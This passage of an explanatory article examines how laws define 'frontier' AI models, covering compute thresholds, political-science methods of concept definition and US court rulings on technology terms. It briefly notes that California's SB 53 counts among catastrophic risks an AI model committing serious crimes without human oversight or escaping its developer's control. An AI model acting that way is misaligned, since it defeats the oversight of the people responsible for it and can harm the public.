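# Defining regulated technologies in law: technical definitions, popular meanings and the case of AI models

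## The name, the legal definition and the thing the law is after

A legal definition of a technology is the part of a statute or regulation that sets which machines, products or programs the rules cover. Legislatures have defined medical devices, drones, encryption software and, in the past few years, the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program does well on its training data. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have statutes on the most capable general-purpose models. California's, for example, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

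Such duties need a test for which models they apply to. In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, describes the problems a vague test would cause. Some companies would follow rules that do not apply to them, out of caution, while others would be liable for breaking rules they did not know applied. The public would also pay for lawsuits over whether the rules applied.

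### Four things behind one phrase

Specialists usually call these systems "frontier models". Discussions of the phrase often run together four things that a drafter has to keep apart.

The label is the word or phrase a law uses for what it regulates, and drafters can choose it freely. For roughly the same class of systems, the EU used "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used "dual-use foundation models", and a California bill that the governor vetoed used "covered models". In general usage, a covered model is any AI model to which a law's duties apply, whatever the law calls it.

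The popular meaning is what ordinary speakers take the label to cover. Direct survey evidence on "frontier model" is hard to find, but explanations written for non-specialists give some idea. In ordinary English a frontier is the edge of known or settled territory. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, stays close to that sense by describing a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use. A California State Assembly committee, explaining the phrase to legislators, wrote of "the largest and most powerful" AI systems. Both explanations are comparative, so whether a model is at the frontier depends on what other models exist at the time.

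The legal definition is the meaning a statute or regulation gives the label for its own purposes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Neither definition depends on how a model compares with others. A definition's extension is the set of actual things it covers, and two definitions with quite different wording can have the same extension this year and different ones next year.

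The target is the set of things the law is meant to regulate because of the harm they could do. SB 53 describes this harm in terms of "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, committed by the model without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

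### Between the label and the definition

California law uses a threshold for training computation to define "frontier models", a term that readers will probably take to mean the best few systems on the market. A model that passed the threshold two years ago is still legally a frontier model, even if it has since fallen well behind. The definition leaves out a new model that rivals the best if its developer found a way to train it with less computation than the threshold.

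Specialists do not agree on its meaning either. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on relative capability, on capability combined with risk, and on training computation, along with the view that "frontier AI" is just hype. It concludes that the term still lacks an agreed definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside inspection of AI companies, gives its own definition and compares it with that of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The federal government added another in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs officials to run classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

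| Where the definition comes from | What makes a model "frontier" | When a model stops being "frontier" |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Training used more than 10^26 operations | Never, unless the definition changes |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability above a threshold set through classified tests | Depends on that threshold |
| Frontier Model Forum | It outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months | When a model at least as good has been in wide use for 12 months |
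| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Its performance is no more than a year behind the best | When it falls further behind |

A computer security specialist might well produce a small model that meets the executive order's test but none of the others, and a reader could not guess that from the word "frontier".

The same gap appears when a legal term changes but its definition does not. Executive Order 14434, issued in September 2026, tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order changes no statute, and for now the new term means what "artificial intelligence" already meant in federal law. That definition covers systems that work towards goals set by humans and whose predictions, advice or decisions affect a physical or virtual setting, so a spam filter seems to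 qualify. Yet according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, people in the field use "superintelligence" for a theoretical stage at which machines surpass human intellect in every domain. Someone who knows only that usage and reads that an agency has bought a "Super Intelligence" system will be badly misled about what it bought, even though the legal effect of the purchase is the same as before. The order also asks for draft legislation that could change the definition, but only Congress can enact it.

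A gap of this kind need not make a law less effective. If the definition covers the right models, the duties fall on the right developers, however odd the label. The gap harms people who never read the definitions section, such as voters judging whether their legislature has dealt with a danger, journalists describing the law, and customers who assume that someone has checked the product they use.

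### Between the definition and the target

A mismatch between definition and target does more harm, because the definition determines who has duties. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers things outside the target and under-inclusive if it misses things inside it. It can be both at once, and narrowing it to fix over-inclusion will often make under-inclusion worse.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado (2026) describes the problems with legal definitions that cover too much or too little. An over-inclusive definition burdens developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk, because they must still write risk frameworks, undergo audits and file reports. It also makes rules meant for exceptional cases more like general regulation. An under-inclusive definition leaves risky systems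 outside the rules written for them.

The mismatch arises because nobody can measure the property a law targets by looking at the model alone. Whether a model could help someone build a weapon depends on the model, its users, its safeguards and the world's defences. Lawmakers therefore tend to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the targeted property.

Their preferred measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers stored in a form that allows for fractions. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second.) *What Are Frontier AI Models*, from the think tank Third Way, compares compute to roughly the number of times the beads move on an abacus. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed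 by 26 zeros. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would take a little over three years to perform that many.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* treats compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, which is the law's actual target. Either proxy can be inaccurate.

Models trained with more computation are generally more capable, but better methods keep lowering the amount of computation that a given ability requires. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one and picks up much of its behaviour with a fraction of the computation. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats the computation used in "pre-training", the long initial phase of training, as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong. Since regulators first adopted this proxy, two other factors have become more important to capability. One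 is reinforcement learning, a further kind of training, and the other is test-time compute, the computation a finished model uses while working on an answer. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards its total but leaves out test-time compute.

Capability is also only a loose guide to risk. A model may write, translate and reason well yet add little to what a would-be attacker can already do, while a narrower model may be mediocre at most tasks but dangerous at one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) is broadly favourable to training compute as a measure but calls it an "imperfect proxy for risk", since some models trained with a great deal of compute may be of minimal concern and some trained with little may be risky. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly warns that a compute threshold may leave out small models with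 harmful capabilities and swamp evaluators with large benign ones. The Forum's members build the models in question, so they have an interest in where the threshold is set.

Under-inclusion can be deliberate. California's legislature chose to leave some of the possible harm outside SB 53 and explained why in the bill's opening findings. It wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may be needed then.

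The statute's wording makes that uncovered part hard to see, though, because the act defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk that can come only from a "frontier model". Under a literal reading, a model trained just under the threshold could help to kill thousands of people without posing a catastrophic risk in the statutory sense. The findings use the phrase more broadly than the definition allows. A later clause has the same problem. It encourages developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving foundation models that are not frontier models, although every incident in the act's list involves a frontier model, directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk. When drafters define a harm in terms of the technology a law covers, they have no term for the same harm from technology it doesn't cover.

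### Cores, ideal types and two kinds of popularity

One response is to ask what something must have to count as a frontier model. A minimal definition gives the fewest features that something must have to fall under a term. An ideal type describes something that has all the term's features in full, which real cases only approach. Political scientists have a procedure for working out both, called the min-max method.

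For "frontier model", a minimal definition might require only that the model be general-purpose and among the most capable of its time. An ideal type would add that it beats every rival at every task, cost more to train than any earlier model, has abilities its developers did not foresee, and could give a novice real help with a weapon. Each added requirement either reduces the number of models covered or leaves it unchanged. A statute that requires every feature of the ideal type may cover nothing, while one that uses only the minimal definition may cover many harmless models and will need further criteria tied to the law's target.

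A drafter may be tempted to replace this work with one of two substitutes, which are easy to confuse because both are in some sense "popular". One is the popular meaning, which makes the law cover whatever people suppose the label covers. The other is the popular proxy, the measure that other lawmakers already use. Training compute is popular only in the second sense. According to Third Way, it is the most common way for laws to define frontier models. In *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of the existing compute-threshold regimes, every regime attaches its obligations to training compute.

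There is little sign that the public thinks of AI in terms of computation. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, in general or by brand. Robots and science fiction came to 8%, images and videos to 7%, generative AI and large language models to 6%, and search engines to 3%. No answer given by at least 3% of respondents concerned how much computation goes into a model. This evidence is indirect, because Pew asked about "AI" rather than "frontier" or "advanced" AI, and a first association is not a definition. Still, adding the word "frontier" would probably make people think of a more powerful chatbot or robot rather than of arithmetic operations.

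The argument that everybody uses compute is therefore about lawmakers' habits. It may be a good argument, since a shared measure spares companies from sorting their models by a different test in every jurisdiction. But it does not show that ordinary language supports the measure, and evidence about ordinary language does not count in favour of a compute threshold.

### What the two sides want

The main dispute over these laws is whether coverage should depend on a core definition with explicit criteria or on a number that can be checked.

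Those who favour criteria want the statute to describe the kind of model it is meant to cover, using features that bear on the harm. They often propose a capability criterion, which determines coverage by what a model can do. Maldonado objects that a compute threshold may subject two models with identical capabilities to different rules, and proposes that Congress direct a federal centre for AI standards to write and update a capability-based definition. Such a definition does not become outdated just because training gets cheaper.

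Their opponents defend compute as a proxy that people can measure early. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls compute thresholds "not perfect" but among the best options currently available for identifying potentially high-risk models and triggering further scrutiny. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but a model's capabilities generally show only once it exists. Researchers also find it notoriously hard to build benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) that capture what a general-purpose model can do, and risk itself is even harder to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that the governor convened, therefore treats any useful threshold as a compromise between the property that deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure in practice.

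SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", a comparative idea much like the popular one. The department must also consider whether developers can know in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

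A developer can also test its own model against a capability criterion if that criterion is public and specific. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticises the secrecy of the review process under Executive Order 14409 and points to export controls, where the government has long published plain thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy would accept a public compute screen, and also a published list of the cyber capabilities that trigger review.

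The two sides are also closer than their slogans suggest. The Frontier Model Forum regards compute as at best an initial filter, and *Beyond Training* keeps it as a first screen while denying that it can govern what happens after training. Few people on either side would judge how dangerous a model is by training compute alone. They disagree about whether compute should determine who has legal duties at all. The answer depends largely on two factual questions: how much the link between compute and capability has weakened, and how reliably evaluators can now measure capability itself. It also depends on when the duty begins. A duty that begins only at release can be based on test results, but one that begins when training does has to be based on something the developer can know by then.

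## Finding a minimal core under a contested term

Anyone who wants a statute to describe the models it covers has to decide which features to include. Political scientists have long dealt with this kind of problem, because they study things such as democracy, culture and power, and people already use those words in many ways. In *What Makes a Concept Good?*, John Gerring (1999) notes that writers have given "ideology" at least 35 possible attributes. Some of these contradict each other, such as promoting social change and preventing it.

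Most scholars keep the word the public already uses, because few readers would learn an invented one. They then look for a definition that fits ordinary usage but is precise enough to distinguish between cases.

### Fewer features, more cases

The Italian political scientist Giovanni Sartori set out the basic tools in a 1970 article. He separated a term's intension, the features that define it, from its extension, the things it applies to. Collier and Gerring (2009) explain in *Concepts and Method in Social Science* that scholars at the time were applying their basic concepts to political systems worldwide, and Sartori wanted criteria for when a concept still fits.

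Sartori pictured concepts on a ladder of abstraction, where each step down adds a defining feature and usually excludes some cases. Collier and Mahon's *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited* (1993) illustrates the ladder with terms from the German sociologist Max Weber. At the top is domination, in which some people rule over others. Authority is domination that people accept as legitimate. Traditional authority is authority whose legitimacy rests on custom, and patrimonial authority is traditional authority in which the ruler runs the state like a household.

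Conceptual stretching is Sartori's name for applying a term to cases that do not fit its definition. Gerring's 2012 textbook *Social Science Methodology* gives the example of corporatism, a system in which large organisations such as unions and employers' federations bargain at the national level. If the definition requires these organisations to be fairly independent, it does not fit Latin American countries where the state often manipulated the unions. A scholar who calls those countries corporatist anyway has stretched the concept. The scholar could instead leave them out, or climb the ladder by dropping independence from the definition and accepting that "corporatism" now means less. Sartori warned that climbing too far leads to "theoretical vaporization", where a concept becomes so general that it no longer separates one case from another.

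Adding features to a definition narrows it only if a case must have all of them. If any one feature is enough, each new feature brings in more cases, as Gerring points out. In a statute, the difference may come down to one word. A law on models that exceed a compute threshold *and* can help with cyberattacks covers fewer models than the threshold alone would. Replacing *and* with *or* would make the law cover more models than the threshold alone.

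Sartori advised defining a term only by the features that identify its cases and leaving everything else for research. *Conceptual Hierarchies in Comparative Research* (Collier and Levitsky 2009) reports that most scholars studying the new democracies of the late twentieth century similarly kept social and economic conditions out of the definition of democracy, so that they could study those conditions as possible causes or effects. If a country had to be fairly equal to count as a democracy, researchers could not test whether democracy makes countries more equal.

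### Weber's ideal type

Weber took the opposite approach, using the fullest description instead of the barest. To build an ideal type, a researcher picks out features that appear more or less strongly in many actual cases, exaggerates them, and combines them into one consistent picture. "Ideal" refers to ideas and implies no approval, so even a dictatorship can have an ideal type. In an ideal-type bureaucracy, officials follow written rules in every decision and get their jobs purely on merit. No real ministry quite matches this, but a researcher can compare how close two ministries come and where each falls short.

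Gerring borrows the term "ideal type" from Weber without claiming to use it exactly as he did. Weber wrote of "one-sidedly emphasized viewpoints", so two researchers with different interests could build different ideal types of the same thing. Gerring's version is less selective and includes every feature that common usage supports, as long as the features fit together.

### The min-max method

*Putting Ordinary Language to Work* (Gerring and Barresi 2003) combines the minimal definition and the ideal type in one procedure. Gerring's later textbook breaks the work into smaller steps, roughly as follows.

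1. Decide whose usage counts (one academic field, all English speakers, speakers of several languages) and what kind of case the definition is for. For democracy, the cases might be national governments but not families or clubs.
2. Collect definitions, and also examples of the word in use, since people often leave the most obvious features out of their definitions. Stop when new sources only repeat what earlier ones contained.
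3. Separate unrelated senses. A pen for writing and a pen for sheep need two definitions.
4. Discard idiosyncratic usages, which hardly anyone shares.
5. Merge near-synonyms and arrange the remaining features in a table.
6. For the minimal definition, keep the features common to all the remaining usages, and check that together they mark off the right cases.
7. For the ideal type, assemble all the remaining features except any that flatly contradict the rest.

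Gerring and Barresi use the example of "culture", a word whose ambiguity had troubled social scientists. They argue that every definition of culture made for a particular research setting falls between their minimal definition and their ideal type.

A simplified example, with a much shorter list of usages than theirs, shows how this works. People speak of Japanese culture, youth culture, corporate culture and a culture of bacteria. The last uses the word in an unrelated sense, so it is dropped at step 3. The other three all involve ideas and habits that members of a group share and learn from one another, which could serve as a minimal definition. An ideal type might add that the culture has lasted for generations, touches every part of life, differs sharply from its neighbours and feels so natural to its members that they rarely notice it. The culture of a five-year-old software company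 could easily meet the minimum but fall far short of the ideal type, while that of a remote village with centuries-old customs would come closer.

High culture is a harder case, because opera and painting count as "culture" in this sense even for someone who belongs to no group that shares them. The minimal core stands if the analyst sets this aside as another unrelated sense, but otherwise "shared by a group" is no longer common to all usages and has to be dropped. The result therefore depends heavily on what the analyst sets aside in steps 3 and 4, and there is no formula for deciding that. Gerring recommends recording roughly how often each usage occurs, which at least lets others check the choice.

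### Democracy, one feature at a time

Gerring sorts the features people associate with "democracy" into six groups: contested elections, limits on government together with individual rights, majority rule, participation by ordinary citizens, public deliberation, and political equality. The idea of rule by the people underlies them all. It fits nearly every usage but makes a poor test, since all sorts of governments claim to rule on the people's behalf. Gerring suggests free and fair elections as a workable minimum for representative governments, but admits that this definition sounds strange to people who care about the other features.

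The definition Collier and Levitsky found most often in research on new democracies is somewhat stricter. The table below builds it up one feature at a time, then adds one that only some scholars require.

| Feature added | Regimes that leave | What scholars have called them |
|---|---|---|
| Contested elections without massive fraud | One-party states, military juntas, absolute monarchies | Not democracies |
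| Full suffrage | Countries where only men, or only a small elite, can vote | Male democracy, oligarchical democracy |
| Full contestation | Countries that ban important parties | Controlled democracy, restrictive democracy |
| Civil liberties | Countries with real elections but little freedom of speech, assembly or association | Electoral democracy, illiberal democracy |
| Effective power for the elected government | Countries where the army keeps much of the political power | Guarded, protected or tutelary democracy |

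A definition of democracy that requires both elected government and full suffrage excludes Switzerland in 1970, because women could not yet vote in national elections. Without the suffrage requirement, the definition includes Switzerland, along with most of the nineteenth century's elected governments.

Collier and Levitsky call the names in the right-hand column diminished subtypes. An adjective usually narrows a term by adding a feature. A parliamentary democracy, for example, has all the features of a democracy plus a parliamentary government. In "male democracy", however, the adjective marks a missing feature. Scholars who use such names avoid stretching the concept because they claim less about the country, and they also record exactly which feature the country lacks.

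They do not settle where democracy ends, though. Various scholars described Colombia under the National Front, an arrangement that lasted from 1958 to 1974, as a restricted, controlled, limited, oligarchical or elitist democracy. The political scientist Bruce Bagley rejected all these labels and called it an "inclusionary authoritarian regime". He was describing the same country but started from a different concept.

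An ideal type of democracy would draw on all six of Gerring's groups as far as they are compatible, but some conflict. The group on limits to government includes decentralised power, with many points where someone can block a decision, while the majority-rule group includes centralised power. Whoever builds the ideal type has to choose between them or find a compromise.

Gerring also describes a cumulative definition, which ranks features from most to least essential. For democracy, the ranking starts with free and fair elections, and a country counts as more democratic as it adds further features. This allows for degrees while keeping the minimum. However, people who agree on the features may still disagree about their order.

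### Familiar words and sharp borders

Gerring's 1999 article lists eight criteria for a good concept. The word should be recognisable to readers in its new use (familiarity) and catchy (resonance). The term and its list of features should be short (parsimony). The features should belong together (coherence), and the concept's borders with similar concepts should be clear (differentiation). The cases should share many features beyond the defining ones (depth). The concept should also be useful within a wider set of inferences (theoretical utility) and within a field of related cases and features (field utility).

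Gerring mainly argues that these criteria compete, so a scholar who ignores one of them ends up with a worse definition. Familiarity and differentiation conflict especially often. Defining a mother as the person who gives birth to a child is short and easy to apply, but it leaves out adoptive and foster mothers, whom ordinary speakers include without hesitation. A definition that includes them is closer to what people mean, but someone then has to decide how much care makes a person a mother.

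The same problem is worse for "ideology" because it has so many near-synonyms, such as worldview, belief system and political culture. Gerring needs six qualifications to separate it from all of them. For example, an ideology must be coherent but not as systematic as a philosophy, and must last longer than a policy agenda. A definition like this has a clear boundary, but few people would recognise it as what they mean by the word.

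One way to avoid a contested term is to use a new word. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed keeping "democracy" for an unattainable ideal and calling actual systems that partly achieve it "polyarchies". In his textbook, Gerring judges the attempt a failure despite Dahl's prominence, because readers have trouble seeing "polyarchy" without thinking of democracy.

### Terms that stay in dispute

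In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people will never agree on the proper use of certain concepts, which he called "essentially contested". *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts* lists his original four: art, democracy, social justice and Christianity. Gallie thought disputes over them are genuine and each side can have respectable arguments and evidence, though no argument will settle them. The words express approval, and the things they describe have several parts that people can reasonably weigh differently. If Gallie is right, anyone who proposes a minimal definition of democracy is taking a side in the dispute.

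The history of the word supports him. Marossi (2021), in *Conceptual Disputes in Political Theory*, observes that for much of the last century a liberal and a socialist meaning of "democracy" were each mainstream in about half the world. On the socialist view, democracy meant that everyone took an active part in economic and political decisions, with or without formal rights. A usage that common is hardly idiosyncratic, so an honest survey would have to include it. But then free and fair elections are not common to all usages, and the analyst is left with "rule by the people", which does not distinguish democracies from other systems. This is a serious difficulty for the min-max method. The usual minimum for democracy works because the scholars who use it have already chosen the liberal meaning.

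Marossi replies that few concepts are like this. Scholars have argued for decades about "populism", for instance, but mainly because some define it as a political strategy, others as a style of communication and others as an ideology. Marossi attributes the dispute to confusion about what kind of thing they are defining, rather than to deep moral disagreement. Moral disagreement may also play a part, though, since "populist" is also an insult. Scholars also talk past each other when one offers an ideal type and another a set of necessary conditions, and they argue as if the two were rivals. To prevent this, Marossi recommends that scholars keep a minimal and a maximal definition side by side.

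John Gerring and Lee Cojocaru (2025) looked for contested concepts among 383 nouns from encyclopedias of social science. For each noun, they counted the articles in Web of Science, a large database of journals, that contain phrases such as "concept of justice" or "meaning of justice". Nearly a tenth of the nouns had no such articles, while democracy, culture, power and justice each had more than 300. The counts ran from low to high with no obvious break, so they provide no evidence that contested concepts form a separate class.

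The measure is crude, because words that scholars use a lot tend to score high and an article can discuss the concept of power without disputing it. Two checks suggest that it tracks disagreement to some extent. Five political scientists rated how contested 50 of the nouns were, and their ratings correlated with the counts at 0.48. Gerring and Cojocaru also compared how articles used ten of the nouns, on a scale from 1 (strongly consistent) to 4 (strongly inconsistent). Five nouns with a count of zero, including "stagflation" and "martial law", averaged 1.2, while five with high counts, including "citizenship" and "power", averaged 3.4.

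How often scholars mention a noun accounts for about 65% of the variation in its score. Adding how abstract the noun is and how strongly it conveys praise or blame raises this to 71%. Praise and blame alone account for only about 2%, although the link remains when the other factors are included. This fits slightly poorly with Gallie's account, which centres on praise, but a count of articles cannot show whether argument could ever settle a dispute. If the pattern extends to legal labels, disagreement over "frontier model" should grow as more people write about it.

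### When the common core is empty

Another objection is that the features common to every case may be uninformative, or may not exist. Collier and Mahon give a hypothetical example with six cases and six features, in which each case lacks a different feature. A researcher who starts with the five features of one case and drops any that another case lacks will have none left by the sixth case. Yet any two of the cases share four features, so it would be odd to conclude that they are unrelated. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called this pattern a family resemblance.

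Collier and Mahon suggest looking at all the cases together and perhaps treating the category as an ideal type that each case only approaches. A drafter would need a more definite rule, such as requiring at least five of the six features. This would cover all six cases, but the drafter would have to explain why every feature counts equally.

Even a minimal definition that sorts cases correctly may leave out what people mean by the term. "Featherless biped" picks out human beings fairly well, but as Gerring says, it is not what people usually mean by "human". In 1999 Gerring thought that for most abstract concepts Sartori's minimal strategy "simply makes no sense", because no feature belongs to all the cases and only to them. The method that Gerring and Barresi published four years later keeps the minimal definition but pairs it with an ideal type, which preserves the meaning that the minimum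 leaves out. This is a good answer to the "featherless biped" problem, but it does not help when the cases have no common feature.

Differences between languages make an empty core more likely, because each added language brings more usages, and the set of features common to all of them can only shrink or stay the same. Wolof speakers in Senegal, for example, talk about *demokaraasi*, which only roughly matches the English "democracy". The standard reply, a fair one, is that a definition is always for some community of speakers, which its author should specify. The EU cannot avoid the problem by choosing one community, because its laws are equally authentic in 24 languages.

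### What a statute can borrow

A scholar can keep two definitions and use whichever suits the task. Marossi would use a minimal definition to decide which countries are democratic and an ideal type to compare two democracies. A statute, however, needs a definition that settles each case, because a developer has to know whether it must file a report, and it can't tell that from learning that its model is fairly close to the ideal type.

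Much of the procedure is still useful to a drafter. A survey of usages shows what readers are likely to assume about a label and where specialists already disagree. Adding features to a definition one at a time, and recording which cases each one excludes, would work as well for "frontier model" as for "democracy". A statute can also use something like diminished subtypes, by putting lighter duties on things that narrowly miss the full definition. And legislators can describe the clearest cases in a bill's findings, even if the operative definition must be much sparer.

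The min-max method keeps a feature because speakers agree on it, but a legal definition needs features that identify what the law is meant to regulate. The incentives also differ. A country dropped from a scholar's list of democracies can seldom do much about it, but a company may be able to redesign its product to fall just outside a legal definition.

The word "genocide" shows how much scholarly and legal definitions can differ. The 1948 United Nations convention limits the crime to acts meant to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union successfully opposed covering political groups. Between 1975 and 1979, the Khmer Rouge government in Cambodia caused the deaths of about 1.5 to 2 million civilians, but the genocide charges at the later tribunal concerned only its treatment of ethnic and religious minorities. Prosecutors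 had to charge the rest as other crimes, such as crimes against humanity. The judges were bound by the treaty's four kinds of group, whereas a historian can call the whole campaign a genocide and explain the choice in a footnote.

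## How courts read a technology's name

The judges at the Cambodian tribunal at least had a definition to apply. Many statutes name a technology without defining it, and even a careful definition contains undefined words. When companies and regulators disagree about what those words mean, judges decide, often decades later and for a product that nobody had in mind when the legislature voted. American courts follow a few fairly stable rules, so a drafter can predict some of the results.

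### Ordinary words, technical words and defined words

A court normally gives an undefined word the meaning it had for ordinary speakers when the legislature passed the law. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables under the Tariff Act of 1883, which put a 10% duty on imported vegetables but let fresh fruit in free. A firm of New York importers sued the port's customs collector to get the duty back, and its lawyer read out dictionary entries for "fruit" that fit the tomato. The justices agreed that a tomato is botanically a fruit. But they held that tomatoes were vegetables in everyday speech, and therefore in the tariff, because people ate them with the main course and not for dessert.

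Courts give a word its technical meaning instead if the legislature used it as a term of art, a word with a settled special sense in some trade or profession. Two produce dealers testified in *Nix* that their trade used "fruit" and "vegetables" in no special sense, so this rule did not help the importers. The same rule was decisive in *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), a case about a law that requires equal pay for men and women who do equal work under similar "working conditions". Corning paid its night inspectors, who for years were all men, more than the women who did the same job by day. Most people would probably call night work a different working condition, but specialists in job evaluation used the phrase only for surroundings and hazards, such as fumes or the risk of injury. The Court adopted the specialists' meaning and ruled against Corning.

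"Frontier model" would be a weak candidate for a technical reading. A party asking a court to adopt the technical meaning would have to show that the term has a single accepted one, but specialists use it in several senses.

An explicit definition in a statute overrides both the ordinary and the technical meaning of a word. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. The company fired him, and he sued under a 2010 act that protects whistleblowers. The act defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Somers had not done. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), all nine Supreme Court justices ruled against him, although most people would call him a whistleblower.

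This gives drafters a lot of freedom with labels. A California court applying SB 53 should count a model's training operations and ignore whether anyone would still call it a frontier model.

### When the label still matters

Sometimes the label affects the result anyway. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that a friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and front doorknob, but the friend suffered only a minor burn on one thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, under a 1998 act that implements the international treaty on such weapons. The act's definition covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, unless someone has it for a peaceful purpose or one of a few other permitted ones. It covered Bond's chemicals because they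 could cause such harm and she didn't have them for a permitted purpose.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices reversed the conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of them that a court may consider the ordinary meaning of a defined term, especially when the definition is much broader. Ordinary speakers would not say that Bond had used a chemical weapon. The other three justices thought the definition plainly covered Bond's conduct and the ordinary meaning was irrelevant. They ruled for Bond because they thought Congress had no constitutional power to punish such a local crime.

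Roberts also reasoned that the broad reading would have turned nearly every poisoning into a federal crime. States normally handle such crimes, and the Court expects Congress to be very clear when it wants to change that. The label alone might not have been enough to justify the narrow reading. Still, combining a dramatic label with a mundane definition is risky. If Congress put "Super Intelligence" into a criminal statute and kept the present federal definition of AI, a defendant on trial over a spam filter would have a decent argument from *Bond* for a narrower reading.

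### Machines that dial

More often, judges disagree about the wording of the definition itself. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls and texts from an "automatic telephone dialing system". Justia's summary of *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) gives the definition as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers to call, "using a random or sequential number generator", and can then dial them.

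Facebook lets users ask for a text message when someone tries to log in to their account from a new device. Noah Duguid kept getting these texts although he had never had a Facebook account, and he could not make them stop. He sued on behalf of himself and other recipients. His number was already in Facebook's database, so the company's system had not generated it at random.

Duguid argued that the phrase about the number generator modifies only "produce", so any equipment that stores numbers and dials them automatically would qualify. Facebook argued that the phrase also modifies "store", so a system without a number generator could not qualify. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) notes that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had sided with Duguid, while the Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had read the act as Facebook did.

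The US Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for Facebook in *Facebook Inc. v. Duguid* (SCOTUSblog, 2021). It relied partly on a rule of grammar that a modifier at the end of a list normally applies to the whole list. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but cautioned against relying too much on that rule, according to the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group. The rule fails easily, as in "he read and sang loudly", where only the singing is loud.

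The Court therefore followed the grammar over the common understanding of the term. Many people would call a system that texts strangers without human involvement an automatic dialling system. Whether the ruling served the act's purpose depends on how broadly one describes that purpose. Faegre Drinker (2021), another law firm, summarises the Court's view that Congress was worried about machines that might dial emergency lines at random or tie up all of an organisation's consecutively numbered lines. Duguid's reading would also have covered "virtually all modern cell phones", so owners could have broken the law through normal use.

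However, if the purpose was to spare people unwanted automated messages, the ruling left a large gap. Shanor's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* describes random and sequential number generators as obsolescent. A company can contact just as many people from a stored list. Congress had described how the machines of 1991 worked, and thirty years later that description fitted few of the systems that annoyed people.

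### Bump stocks

The National Firearms Act of 1934 also defines a device by how it works. A "machinegun" is a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger", without manual reloading. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether this definition covers a semiautomatic rifle with a bump stock.

A semiautomatic rifle fires one shot each time the shooter engages the trigger. A bump stock replaces the part that rests against the shoulder with a casing in which the rest of the rifle can slide. After the first shot, the recoil pushes the rifle back, away from the shooter's finger, which stays still on a small ledge. The shooter's other hand pushes the rifle forward, the trigger bumps into the finger, and the rifle fires again. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor put the rate at 400 to 800 rounds a minute. A professional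 shooter pulling the trigger quickly can fire about 180, and the military's M16 rifle in automatic mode fires 700 to 950.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had concluded more than ten times that such rifles were not machine guns. In October 2017, a gunman with bump stocks killed 58 people and wounded over 500 at a music festival in Las Vegas. The next year, the agency reversed its position and told owners to destroy or hand in their bump stocks within 90 days or face prosecution. Michael Cargill handed in two and sued.

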